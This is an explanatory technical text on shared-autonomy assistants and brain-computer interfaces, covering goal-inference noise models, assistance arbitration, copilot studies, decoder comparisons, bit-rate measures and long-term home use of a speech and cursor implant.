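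The assistance level usually rises with the assistant's confidence. One common measure of confidence is the probability of the most likely goal minus that of the second most likely. Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, use entropy instead. They divide the entropy of the goal probabilities by the largest entropy possible and subtract the result from 1 to get the level. For two goals at 85% and 15%, the first rule gives a level of 0.70 and the entropy rule gives 0.39.

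Only the person's inputs should count as evidence about their goal. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, point out that if the assistant also counted the robot arm's movement, its own help towards a goal would raise the probability it assigned to that goal, whatever the person did.

### The noisy-rational model

The factor P(input | position, goal) is the noise model. A common choice treats the person as noisily rational, meaning that they usually give good inputs for their goal and give bad ones less often the worse they are:

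P(input | position, goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The cost measures how far the input falls short of the best one for that goal. As in the earlier menu example, a larger β means the person is more accurate, and at β = 0 they push at random.

Suppose two goals are equally likely, and the person's push points 20 degrees from goal 1 and 40 degrees from goal 2. Let the cost be the angle in radians, which is 0.35 for goal 1 and 0.70 for goal 2. With β = 10, the push is exp(3.5), or about 33, times as likely if the person wants goal 1 as if they want goal 2, so the probability of goal 1 rises from 50% to 97%. With β = 1, the push is only 1.4 times as likely, and the probability rises to 59%.

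The same β also determines how many directions the person can choose between. The last column of this table shows the largest number of equal sectors a full circle can be split into if the person is to hit the intended sector 95% of the time with a single push aimed at its middle.

| β | Average error in direction | Probability of goal 1 after the push | Directions hit 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
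| 10 | 6° | 97% | 10 |
| 2.9 | 20° | 73% | 3 |
| 1 | 49° | 59% | 1 |

An assistant that assumes β = 10 for someone whose β is really 1 therefore credits them with ten usable directions when they can't reliably signal left or right to the robot. It also wrongly treats their goal as nearly certain after one push.

If β were really 10, the person would miss by 20 degrees or more only 3% of the time, so a miss that large suggests that β is set too high. Bayes' rule doesn't account for this because it only compares the goals with each other, and it gives one goal a probability of 97% even when the push fits neither goal well. An assistant that often receives such pushes should lower β.

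Real systems use more detailed cost functions. Javdani and colleagues include the cost of the remaining route to the goal. In *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026) give 70% of the weight to error in the direction of the push and 30% to error in its size. They fitted a β of 10 to 1,968 cursor movements with known goals. With their weights, the push in the example would give goal 1 a probability of 92% if both goals called for the same size of push.

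With a cost based on angle, a habit can also look like noise. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012) noticed in *Assistive Teleoperation* that some people move a robot in one dimension at a time. If they reach for an object diagonally ahead by going sideways and then forwards, they start with an "error" of 45 degrees, although they are moving as they meant to.

### Gaussian noise and errors that last

Genua and colleagues use a Gaussian noise model, in which the evidence depends on the square of the error. It differs most from the noisy-rational model for inputs that point far from both goals. For example, a spasm might make the person push 90 degrees away from goal 1 and 70 degrees away from goal 2. The noisy-rational model with the angle as cost and β = 2.9 gives odds of 2.7 to 1 in favour of goal 2, the same as for any other push that is 20 degrees closer to one goal. A Gaussian with a standard deviation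 of 24.5 degrees, which gives the same 73% for the example push, gives odds of 14 to 1. The noisy-rational model is therefore safer for someone with occasional large involuntary movements.

Genua and colleagues also smooth the update by keeping a fifth of each goal's old probability, whatever the new evidence. If their likelihoods peak at 1, a single reading can change the odds between two goals by a factor of at most 5.

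Both models, as these systems apply them, treat each error as independent of the last. In the example with β = 1, five identical pushes multiply the odds by the same factor five times, raising the probability of goal 1 from 59% after one push to 85% after five. That is correct only if the person's errors are independent. If all five pushes share a single error, because the person has misjudged where the goal is or their arm is pulling to one side, they provide no more evidence than one push, and the probability should stay at 59%. If the errors are Gaussian with a correlation of 0.5 from one push to the next, five pushes provide as much evidence as about 2.3 independent ones, and the correct probability is 69%.

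Fast sampling makes this overconfidence worse. BRACE, Farhadi and colleagues' system, runs about 27 times a second, so it collects five readings in under a fifth of a second, often before the person can correct the first error by sight. A value of β fitted at one sampling rate will also be wrong at another. BRACE smooths its probabilities over time and adjusts them to match how often its predictions were right, which should remove some of the overconfidence.

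### What a wrong β does to the help

If the assistant assumes too high a β, it takes over early and is often wrong. When a person's β is really 1, a push like the one in the example means there is about a 41% chance that they want goal 2, but an assistant that assumes a β of 10 calculates a 3% chance. If the assistance level is the difference between the two goals' probabilities, the assistant gets 94% of the control. If the person then pushes straight at goal 2, the robot still heads to within about a degree of goal 1 until the assistant updates its estimate. That push brings the probabilities back to 50% each, and another like it raises goal 2 to 97%. The robot may therefore lurch from one goal to the other with each unsteady movement.

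If β is too low, the assistant helps too late. When a steady person keeps pushing in a direction 20 degrees closer to goal 1 than to goal 2, the assistant needs one push to reach 95% confidence in goal 1 if β = 10, three if β = 2.9 and nine if β = 1. By the ninth push, the person may have done the hard part themselves, including the final alignment, where help would have been most useful.

A change of goal also takes longer to register than it should. The update treats the goal as fixed, so if ten pushes have favoured goal 1, it takes ten equally clear pushes towards goal 2 to return to even odds. An assistant can avoid this by gradually discounting old evidence, but it will then be less certain about the goals of people who don't change their minds.

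### Early experiments with robot arms

*Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) tested what happens when a robot guesses a person's goal wrongly. Eight students used camera-tracked arm movements to control a robot called HERB and tried to grasp the farther of two objects. The robot's own plan led to the right object in half of the tasks, and in the other half it led to whichever object was closest, which at first was the wrong one. A timid version of the assistance never took full control, while an aggressive version did so once the robot's confidence passed a threshold.

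The tasks took about 28 seconds on average. A wrong plan added 30 seconds, and aggressive help took 19 seconds longer than timid help overall, mainly because it did badly when the plan was wrong. On hard tasks with a correct plan, aggressive help was faster for every participant. The overall average therefore depends on the experimenters' decision to make the robot wrong half the time. Aggressive help would do better with an accurate noise model, but eight people are too few to show how accurate the model would have to be.

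Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* that arbitration should depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on the particular user. One way to represent confidence in the user is to fit a noise model's β to each person.

Javdani and colleagues compared blending with a system that helps towards all the goals at once, in proportion to their probabilities. Ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a glass, once with each system. They were significantly faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021). They still tended to prefer blending, though not significantly, and rated it higher for feeling in control.

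The recordings show why people differed. Some who liked the new system let the robot do most of the task and gave input only to choose between objects. One gave no input along one axis, because the robot's help already went the right way for every object. Several who preferred blending often gave input that opposed the robot's help. Javdani and colleagues' model assumes that people give the same inputs with help as without it, which was not true of either group. People who give less input because the robot is helping also give it less evidence about their goal.

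### Copilots that learn from a simulated pilot

*Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) replaced the list of goals and the explicit noise model with a neural network that acts as a copilot. The network learns by trial and error which actions lead to good results, given the situation and what the pilot is doing. The copilot replaces the pilot's action only when it is worse than the best action by more than a set margin, called pilot tolerance. Twelve people tested a copilot in the Lunar Lander game. In a second study, people were asked to fly a real drone to a landing pad and point its camera at a chosen object. In that study the copilot acted only when the pilot pressed no keys, so it could not correct a wrong key press.

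An assistant without an explicit noise model still depends on assumptions about the pilot, because its network usually trains with a simulated one. *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings* (2022) tests three assistants with the same simulated pilots. The paper's own assistant landed an average of 0.08 metres from the target, against 0.33 and 0.40 metres for the earlier methods by Javdani's and Reddy's groups. One reason is that both earlier methods assume the pilot flies straight towards the target, whereas the simulated pilots, like real ones, first flew to a point above it and then descended. The test favoured the new assistant because the same researchers designed the simulated pilots.

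An assistant trained with simulated pilots can still help human pilots. *From Novice to Skilled* (2023), a later paper from the same project, reports that 28 people landed a real drone successfully in 51.4% of attempts alone and 98.2% with assistance.

McMahan and colleagues (2024), in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, make the copilot step in less often. They train an expert program that knows the goal, record its actions, remove the goal from the recordings and train a copilot on what is left. A separate rule compares the pilot's action with the copilot's and plays one or the other without blending them. It plays the copilot's action only if that action has a higher expected value across all the possible goals. For example, if the pilot is about to crash, a correction is better wherever they want to land. They also prove a lower limit on the combined system's performance, based on the performance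 of the pilot and of the copilot.

This rule avoids estimating β, but it only corrects errors that are bad for every goal, not errors that swap one goal for another. If a person aims at the left landing pad and their hand slips towards the right one, the slip goes uncorrected because it is a good action for someone who wants the right pad.

### BRACE with people and with simulated users

BRACE combines the noisy-rational model with a neural network that sets the assistance level based on the probabilities of all the goals and the distances to obstacles and targets. Farhadi and colleagues trained the network with a simulated person. To make that person's errors realistic, they analysed 798 paths from 23 people who had steered a cursor with brain signals recorded through the scalp. The simulated person moves smoothly, with added noise averaging 3.2% of the path length. Each error is half the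 previous error plus half a new random value, so errors last for several steps.

This filter gives a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors but only 0.03 between errors five steps apart. Farhadi and colleagues describe the noise as "1/f", which contains slow drifts as well as quick jitter, but with a filter this simple the effect of an error fades within a few steps. The simulated person is therefore better at recovering from a steady pull to one side than many real people would be. BRACE stayed above 92% of its best performance when the strength and pattern of the noise changed, though these tests apparently used the same kind of simulated person.

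Twelve people then used a game controller to move a cursor past obstacles to targets on a screen. Each made 72 attempts in every condition, including one in which they set the assistance level themselves.

| Condition | Success | Time | Path efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s | 0.43 |
| Person sets the level | 86.8% | 4.50 s | 0.82 |
| Reddy's copilot | 89.8% | 5.62 s | 0.75 |
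| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s | 0.63 |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s | 0.89 |

The gain over no assistance is large, and the least skilled participants also improved. But Farhadi and colleagues excluded people with a history of neurological disease that could affect movement, so the study provides no evidence about people with tremor or weakness, whom such systems are often meant to help. BRACE also showed people which goal it had inferred and how much help it was giving, which may explain part of its advantage. Participants were faster when they set the level of help themselves than with either of the older copilots, and this method needs no noise model for the arbitration.

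The remaining tests used simulated people. In one, the pilot was an expert program with 30% random noise added at each step, and it moved a two-jointed arm to targets. The pilot reached 2.4 targets a minute alone, 3.7 with IDA and 4.8 with BRACE. Noise that is new at every step is the easiest kind to remove, because blending with a steady command averages it out. A person whose errors persist from one step to the next would probably gain less. In the other test, a simulated arm placed a cube in one of three similar bins. BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, Reddy's copilot 74% and IDA 68%.

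Farhadi and colleagues also let the results of the control task change how BRACE calculates goal probabilities. Success rose from 81.5% with a fixed goal model to 94.9% with this joint training. But joint training adjusts the probabilities partly to improve cursor performance, so they may no longer match how often the person wants each goal. An assistant shouldn't use these probabilities to estimate how precisely the person moves or how many options the person can use without checking them against new recordings.

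### Gaze, resistance and people who change their minds

Gaze can identify the object a person wants when their joystick movements are too noisy to do so. Genua and colleagues tracked where people looked on a screen as well as how they moved the controller. A person whose hand shakes may still look steadily at the object they want. However, someone comparing two objects looks at both, so gaze doesn't always reveal their choice.

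Twenty people, about 22 years old on average, used the system to pick three items out of a tote with a robot arm. They took 4.4 seconds per item, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds for two older systems that set the level of assistance by distance to the target. They also moved the controller at least 60% less. Their ratings of felt control didn't differ significantly from those for the better of the two older systems (5.65 against 5.80 out of 7). The experiment changed the evidence and the arbitration rule together and had no condition without assistance, so it can't show how much of the gain came from gaze. Genua and colleagues plan to test that next.

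Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, tested what happens when the person's goal changes. Their noise model compares both the latest command and the last six commands with the robot's plan for each goal. Using only the latest command makes the estimate change with every tremor, while using only the last six makes it respond slowly when the person changes goals.

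Besides blending, their system changes how easily the arm moves. While the system's confidence is below a threshold, the arm resists movement in every direction, but less towards the goal the system has inferred. At half the threshold, with the study's settings, the resistance is three times as strong away from that goal as towards it. Above the threshold, the arm pulls towards the goal. The arm's response shows the person which goal the system has inferred, so they can correct it before it takes over.

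Twelve people, nine of them with a background in robotics, each grasped stationery in 36 trials. In some trials they kept one goal, in some they switched once, and in some they wavered between two. A sound told them when to switch. People were faster with ordinary blending than with no assistance, but blending didn't reduce the disagreement in direction between their commands and the robot's. When people wavered, the disagreement was greater with blending than with no assistance. Adding the guidance to blending made people faster still and significantly reduced the disagreement, and ten of the twelve preferred this version.

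Lower disagreement could also mean that people gave in to the robot, but then they would probably have taken longer to reach the right object. Unlike the other two conditions, the guidance system also steered the arm away from positions where it moves badly, so the gain may not all come from showing people the robot's guess. Real indecision is also likely to be messier than switching when given a signal.

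### Helping before the goal is clear

Researchers disagree about how much an assistant should help while it is still unsure of the goal. Farhadi and colleagues prove that the best assistance level falls as the entropy of the goal probabilities rises, but increases as obstacles leave less room. Javdani and colleagues' system can help at full strength even when it has no idea which goal the person wants.

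The proof assumes that as the level of help increases, its benefit rises smoothly to a peak and then falls. It also assumes that a little extra help benefits the person's true goal more than it benefits all the goals on average. If every goal gains equally from the same help, the second assumption fails, and the best level in the formula no longer depends on uncertainty.

Equal gains are common early in a movement. Javdani and colleagues choose the movement with the lowest expected cost over all the goals. Far from any goal, with the costs they used, this amounts to adding a push to the person's command in the average of the directions to the goals, weighted by probability. With two equally likely goals, the strength of that push depends on the angle between them:

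| Angle between the goals | Strength of help, compared with a known goal |
|---|---|
| 20° | 98% |
| 60° | 87% |
| 120° | 50% |
| 180° | None |

In the earlier example the goals were 20 degrees apart, so an assistant could give almost full help without knowing which one the person wanted. Javdani and colleagues' system also gives no help directly between two goals, so the two positions agree there.

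They also differ in the machine's objective. BRACE blends in an expert program that is rewarded for approaching the nearest goal, so a high assistance level can carry the person to the wrong place. Lowering the level is the right protection against this. A push averaged over the possible goals already allows for uncertainty in its direction, so it needs less of this protection. Genua and colleagues also average over the goals, but their entropy rule gives no help when all six are equally likely, even if the arm has to travel to the same tote for any of them. Their system took 2.6 seconds on average to reach 90% confidence, more than half the time it took to fetch an item.

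*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), an extended version of Javdani's paper, reports an experiment in which a system that waited for a confident prediction before helping took 29.4 seconds on average to start, and helped only 31% of the time.

The experiments with people don't settle the matter. In the BRACE study, the assistance level rose from 0.28 at the start of a movement to 0.74 later on, as the theorem predicts. But the training reward penalised help far from the targets and rewarded it near them. These terms and the general penalty for helping would alone push the level to 0.83 near a target when the system is certain, and to zero far away, so the level would have risen even if the theorem were false. In a separate test, Farhadi and colleagues gave every goal equal probability, which left the network with no information about the person's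 goal. Success dropped by 7.4% and movements took 27% longer. Information about the goal was useful, but much of the help evidently didn't depend on it.

Helping early can also make it easier to infer which object a person with noisy input wants, because moving the hand closer to the objects widens the angle between them. Suppose two objects are 10 cm apart and the person's average error is 20 degrees. From 50 cm away, the objects are only 11 degrees apart, and a push straight at one of them raises the probability that it is the target to just 64%. From 10 cm away, they are 53 degrees apart, and the same push raises the probability to 93%.

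This works only if the list contains the real goal and moving forwards is harmless. If the person wanted to stop, or to reach for something behind them, the robot would push the wrong way. Moving forwards also uses up the time for choosing. When the hand is 10 cm from the objects and moving at 10 cm a second, the person has about a second left, which is enough for several corrections. At 40 cm a second they have a quarter of a second, which is barely enough for one, so the assistant has to slow down before the paths to the two objects separate.

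## Brain-computer interface trials

Shared-control software has to estimate how a person's inputs scatter around what they intend. Researchers who test brain-computer interfaces can measure much of that scatter. These interfaces turn recorded brain signals into movements of a cursor, a virtual hand or a robot arm, without using the person's muscles. The experimenter sets the target, and so knows roughly what the person intends at each moment. The computer stores both the brain signals and the executed action. Researchers can also change the decoder, the program that converts signals into movements, and compare how much control the same person has with each one.

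### From brain signals to cursor velocity

Singer-Clark, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Speech motor cortex enables BCI cursor control and click*, worked with a 45-year-old man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells that control muscles. He had 256 electrodes in a part of the brain best known for controlling speech. Every 10 milliseconds, the system computed two measures of nerve activity per electrode and used these 512 numbers to update the cursor's velocity:

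vₜ = α vₜ₋₁ + (1 − α) β D fₜ

Here fₜ is the list of 512 numbers, and the matrix D turns them into a horizontal and a vertical velocity. The gain β sets the overall speed, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous velocity carries over. The researchers asked the man to try to move the cursor to a series of targets, then fitted D by linear regression, assuming that he always intended to go straight to each target. He hit his first target without help 40 seconds into his first session.

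The decoded velocity is noisy because nerve cells fire irregularly and the electrodes pick up only a few of them. The cells also respond to other things the person does. When the man spoke a word while moving the cursor, his median time to reach a target rose from about 3.5 to 4.5 seconds. An assistant that measured his precision while he was silent would overestimate it during a conversation.

With α = 0.9, a typical value in the study, smoothing cuts random jitter in the cursor's velocity to about 23% of its original size if the errors in successive updates are independent. It also makes the cursor lag about 90 milliseconds behind a change of intention. Smoothing reduces drift much less, because the cursor's position is the sum of its past velocities and slow errors accumulate. After one second, the position is only about 5% less scattered than without smoothing.

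More electrodes also improve the signal-to-noise ratio of decoded movements. In *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025) split each decoded velocity into a part pointing towards the target, counted as signal, and a part at right angles to it, counted as noise. The ratio of signal to noise rose with the number of electrodes raised to a power between 0.34 and 0.43, so doubling the ratio takes five to eight times as many electrodes. It would take four times as many if the noise on each electrode were independent.

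Noise measured moment by moment can be a poor guide to what a person can do, though. When Singer-Clark and colleagues replayed their recordings through a decoder, the decoded direction was off by 39 degrees on average. Under the noisy-rational model from the previous section, someone with that average error couldn't choose between two opposite directions with 95% reliability from a single push. Yet the man selected the right square from a grid of up to 196 about 93% of the time, because he had a few seconds to watch the cursor and correct it. The 39-degree average also includes the time before he reacted to each new target, so part of it isn't noise.

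### Bits per second in a grid task

Researchers usually test cursor control with a grid of squares. One square lights up, and the person moves the cursor there and clicks. The score is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / time

where N is the number of squares, and a negative result counts as zero. One square is left out of the count because a real keyboard needs a delete key. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one because the person would have to use that key to undo it.

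In Singer-Clark and colleagues' study, the man made 1,175 correct selections and 88 wrong ones. He averaged 1.67 bits per second with 36 squares and 2.90 with 196. At the higher rate, he made one correct selection every 2.6 seconds, after subtracting errors. The best earlier published study of this kind, which used electrodes in the brain area that controls the arm and hand, reported 1.4, 2.2 and 4.16 bits per second for its three participants. The facial-muscle headband described earlier averaged about 0.4 on a different measure.

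The grid score is stricter than channel capacity. On the fine touch dial, the person hits the intended sector 38% of the time. The capacity is 1.90 bits, but the grid score is zero because misses outnumber hits. The coarse dial has a grid score of 1.44 bits per press, so the grid score ranks the coarse dial above the fine one, as goal-attainment power does with ζ = 2.

The grid score does not measure how far a missed click lands from the target. In the study, 107 of the 111 clicks that missed the target square landed less than half a square away from it. Errors this small suggest that the man knew where he wanted to click and the decoder was slightly off, so a little more space around each button could prevent many of these misses.

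### A menu of nine commands

A continuous decoder lets the cursor move in any direction at any speed. In *Less is more*, Alcolea, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do better when the decoder can choose from only a few set velocities. They used nine: up, down, left and right, each at two speeds, and stop. Every 50 milliseconds, the decoder estimated how likely each command was and carried out the most likely one, or a blend when commands were about equally likely.

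Few people have brain implants, so Alcolea and colleagues simulated one with 48 able-bodied novices, who wore a glove that recorded the angles of their finger and hand joints. A neural network trained on recordings from monkeys converted the hand movements into the firing rates of 45 to 82 simulated nerve cells, and a decoder used these to move a cursor. Each person used one of four decoders on four visits. On each visit, they had 64 chances to reach a small target within 20 seconds and stay on it for half a second.

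Two of the continuous decoders were Kalman filters, which combine the brain signals with a prediction based on the cursor's previous movement. ReFIT is a version of this filter that adjusts its calibration to the person's presumed intentions. The third continuous decoder used direct regression, much like the matrix D above. The last column of the table gives goal-attainment power over the eight target positions, with ζ = 2, no discount for delay and the same success rate for every target.

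| Decoder | Targets hit out of 64 | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| Nine preset velocities | 59.4 | 2.78 bits |
| Direct regression | 36.1 | 1.35 bits |
| ReFIT Kalman filter | 25.2 | 0.31 bits |
| Velocity Kalman filter | 16.7 | −0.88 bits |

If a usable option has to work 90% of the time, reaching one of these targets was a usable option only with the nine commands. Counting commands while ignoring noise would reverse this ranking, because nine commands provide 3.2 bits per update and a continuous velocity provides an unlimited number.

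These results support the claim that coarser commands can give a person more control, but they don't show that coarser outcomes do. The menu limited how the cursor moved, but the cursor could still go to the same places. People reached diagonal targets as often as the others by moving in staircase steps, which added only about 0.2 seconds. Replacing the eight targets with two large ones would also raise the success rate, but it would leave people with fewer destinations.

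The study also doesn't show that continuous control is worse in principle. A continuous decoder can produce all nine velocities available to the discrete one, so the best possible continuous decoder would do at least as well. The three continuous decoders that Alcolea and colleagues tested made poorer use of the signals.

One reason may be that the menu made it easier to stop. Once near a target, people took 1.1 seconds on average to settle on it with the menu and 1.5 to 2.1 seconds with the other decoders. But ReFIT also let people stop the cursor, and they still missed most targets with it. Alcolea and colleagues speculate that the menu teaches people to give simple commands such as "go left", which a decoder can recognise more accurately than an exact speed and angle. People did use single, unblended commands more on each visit, with the share of time rising from 54% on the first to 67%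 on the last.

A decoder's accuracy in reproducing the calibration movements didn't predict how many targets people later hit (r = −0.03). The menu decoder was worse than average at reproducing them because it can't draw a smooth curve. A designer who chose a decoder by this measure could therefore reject the one that gives people the most control.

Alcolea and colleagues then tested the menu on a monkey with a real implant, alternating it with a continuous decoder in 3.5-minute blocks. The monkey hit 61% of targets with the menu and 37% with the continuous decoder, and did better with the menu in 31 of 38 pairs of blocks. This suggests that the advantage isn't just a product of the simulation. But the test used only one animal, a different continuous decoder from the three in the human study, and a time limit of only two seconds.

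Nobody in the study was paralysed, and the novices had only four visits to learn. The comparison also left out modern neural-network decoders, which might narrow the gap.

The grid results from the man with ALS show that a continuous decoder can work well with fine targets. His score rose when the squares became smaller, but the researchers had also changed how the cursor responded to speed. The new setting slowed the cursor when the decoder's output was below a threshold speed and sped it up when the output was above it. For example, it halved a speed at a quarter of the threshold and doubled one at four times the threshold. Like a stop command, this suppresses noise when the person is trying to hold still. Smaller squares alone can't explain why he made 17% more net selections per second on the finer grid, so the new settings or his extra months with the implant must have helped.

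### Four finger movements at once

Willsey and colleagues decoded finger movements instead of cursor movements. Their participant, a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, had 192 electrodes in the hand area of his brain. He controlled a virtual hand on a screen by trying to move his own fingers. The thumb moved in two directions, the index and middle fingers moved together, and the ring and little fingers moved together, which gave four independent movements.

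In each trial he had to move two of the three finger groups to new positions, keep the third still and hold all three in place for half a second. He completed 98.7% of the trials, at 64 targets a minute. In the last four blocks he completed every trial, at 76 targets a minute. On a simpler task with only two movements, he reached 88 targets a minute and a throughput of 2.60 bits per second. Willsey and colleagues calculated that throughput for comparison with earlier monkey studies. It didn't come from a grid task, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2.90 above.

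Having more movements available slowed him only slightly when he didn't need them. On the two-movement task, he took 1.21 seconds per trial with the four-movement decoder and 1.11 with the two-movement decoder, a difference that wasn't significant. By contrast, restricting the commands on the nine-command menu made a large difference.

If each target takes up a fifth of a movement's range, as in the two-movement task, four movements allow 5⁴ = 625 hand positions, or 9.3 bits. The trials don't show that all 625 are usable, because no trial asked the participant to move all three finger groups at once. He also noticed that the groups were not fully independent. When he pulled down with his little finger, the other groups tended to follow, causing errors in several movements at once. An assistant that modelled the noise in each finger separately would miss the correlation between these errors.

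The man then used the virtual fingers to fly a simulated four-rotor drone. The thumb moved it forwards, backwards and sideways, and the other two groups controlled its height and rotation. He completed an obstacle course 12 times, averaging 222 seconds per run. When rings appeared at random, he flew through 28 in ten minutes. The program gently pulled his virtual fingers back to neutral whenever they were within 10% of it, so that small errors didn't move the drone. He said flying depended on "tiny little finesses off a middle line". These small movements therefore had to be larger than the noise the program suppressed.

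### The device's rate and the person's rate

Some published information rates measure the hardware, not a person's control. In *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second in a high-density intracortical brain-computer interface*, Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues tested a Paradromics implant in two sheep. They played short tones and identified each one from recordings of the part of the brain that processes sound, reaching rates of 202 and 230 bits per second.

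The sheep didn't choose the tones or try to do anything. The test measured a channel from a sound to the decoder, whereas control depends on a channel from a person's intention to an outcome. Information about an intention has to pass through the person's choice, their nerve cells, the electrodes and the decoder, so the slowest stage limits the overall rate.

Paradromics' own page, *Think Fast*, describes the 200 bits per second as over 20 times faster than the initial reported performance of systems like Neuralink's, a rival implant. This comparison is between sheep hearing tones and people moving cursors. The benchmark is still useful for comparing hardware, because it doesn't depend on a user's skill or motivation. Perkins and colleagues also point out that a device can use spare capacity to reduce delay and errors, which would help a person even if they never made choices faster than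 10 bits per second.

Bit rates in people are rising too. *Рекорд мозга* (Antipov 2026) reports that Neuralink announced in October that a participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second, which is one person's record and not a typical rate. In September 2026, Paradromics announced that the first person with its implant had used it to speak in real time, choosing her own words. Bit rates from that kind of use would be better evidence of how much control a person has than the sheep benchmark is.

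### A copilot that knows where the blocks are

Another way to improve an interface is to add a machine that helps with the task. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, used electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through the scalp. EEG needs no surgery, but its signals are much weaker than those from implants. Four people, one of them paralysed from the waist down, moved a cursor or robot arm by performing or attempting certain movements, such as moving the left leg. During training, the researchers placed the prompts on the screen in positions unrelated to the movements, so that the decoder couldn't learn to follow people's eyes.

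In the cursor task, participants had to move a cursor to one of eight targets and hold it there for half a second. The participant with paralysis had a target hit rate 3.9 times as high with the copilot as without it.

The second task used a different copilot. A camera system located four blocks and four crosses on a tabletop, and the participant steered the arm between them. Whenever the arm came within 2.54 cm of the centre of an available block or cross, it automatically picked up or put down a block. Without the copilot, the participant had to hold the arm over the right place. The table shows how often each participant moved one block to its cross.

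| Participant | Without copilot | With copilot |
|---|---|---|
| With paralysis | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Able-bodied, first | 10 of 32 | 25 of 32 |
| Able-bodied, second | 3 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Able-bodied, third | 12 of 32 | 30 of 32 |

In a longer version, participants moved all four blocks in a set order. The participant with paralysis finished in about six and a half minutes with the copilot and couldn't finish without it, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025). He finished despite a 31% success rate on single blocks, partly because the longer task let people correct mistakes, for example by picking a block up again after placing it on the wrong cross.

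These gains come from the person and the copilot together. One way to separate their contributions is to estimate how often the copilot would succeed if the person's signals were random. With four blocks and four crosses, an arm that reached each with equal probability would pick the right pair one time in 16, or twice in 32 attempts on average. The participant with paralysis succeeded ten times, which would be very unlikely by chance. So he was choosing which block went where, at least some of the time, while the copilot did the precise positioning and grasping. A trial with random signals would be a better test, because a randomly moving arm probably wouldn't reach every block equally often.

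The results may also be better than most people with paralysis could expect at present. Two other people with paraplegia dropped out of the study after one day because their EEG didn't change enough when they tried to move their legs. Lee and colleagues note that other movements might have worked for them.

### When the goal isn't on the list

The arm's copilot searched for only two kinds of object, labelled "small cube" and "cross". It didn't help a person put a block between two crosses or push it aside, and it could get in the way. Neighbouring blocks were at least 12 cm apart, and the arm would pick up a block within a zone about 5 cm across, which left a gap of about 7 cm between zones. A person steering the arm through the middle of that gap with a spread of 3 cm would pick up an unwanted block about a quarter of the time.

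The copilot could also misread goals that were on its list. In four of the long trials by the participant with paralysis, it used a stricter rule that took into account the direction of movement as well as distance. Twice it failed to put down a block when the arm had reached a cross, and once it picked up the wrong block. Each mistake delayed him by 5 to 18 seconds.

A measure of total control can rise even when a person loses the goals that are not on a copilot's list. Suppose a person has 32 possible goals and achieves each of them 20% of the time alone. A copilot raises this to 80% for the 16 goals on its list but makes the other 16 impossible. With ζ = 2, goal-attainment power rises from 0.36 to 3.36 bits. A switch that turns the copilot off would restore the lost goals if the person can operate it reliably with the same noisy signals.

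### Typing with a language model

*Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a typing interface that also relies on a machine to finish the person's action, but with a far longer list of possible goals. Two people with paralysis, one with ALS and one with a spinal cord injury, had electrodes in the brain areas that control movement. They tried to type on an imaginary keyboard. Each of its 30 keys corresponded to moving one finger up, moving it down or curling it. A neural network estimated the probability of each character, and a language model turned these probabilities into a sentence.

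The faster participant reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong. The other reached 47 characters a minute (Nature Asia, 2026).

If each character counts as a free choice among 30 keys, the faster participant's rate is 9 bits per second, three times the cursor rate of the man with ALS. At 1 bit per character, the figure Zheng and Meister use for English, it is 1.8 bits per second. Neither figure is the rate at which the participant could type arbitrary text, because the language model uses its knowledge of English to correct the decoder's errors. If the decoder alone got 90% of characters right, for example, the person would type a random ten-character password correctly 35% of the time. The language model couldn't help, because the characters in a random password don't predict one another, and it might replace the password with ordinary words.

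The language model takes away little control when people write ordinary messages. In some sessions, people could type any sentence they liked, and the researchers afterwards asked them what they had meant to write. The researchers' question matters because a language model's mistakes can be fluent English, so a reader who didn't know the intended sentence might miss them.

An assistant could keep two estimates of control for someone who types with a brain-computer interface, one with the language model for messages and one without it for names, passwords and web addresses. The trial sessions were short and supervised, although *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes a man who used a speech and cursor interface at home for nearly two years.

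## Assistive devices observed in daily use

People who use a device at home choose their own tasks and can take as long as they need on most of them. Laboratory scores can therefore underestimate what a person gets done in a day with the same device.

Casey Harrell, who agreed to be named, is the man with ALS who tested cursor control in the grid task. He also used his implant at home. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* covers nearly two years of his use.

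### Nearly two years with a speech and cursor implant

For the first nine months after surgery, Harrell could use the implant only when a researcher was there to connect it. On day 281 his care partners took over connecting it, which takes about 20 minutes a day. He used the system on 364 of the next 397 days, for an average of 9.5 hours a day, and his total use passed 3,800 hours.

He mostly used the decoder to talk. It turned his attempts to speak into text, which a synthetic voice could read out. He produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute, whereas he had managed 6.3 with a head-controlled mouse and 6.8 with an expert interpreter.

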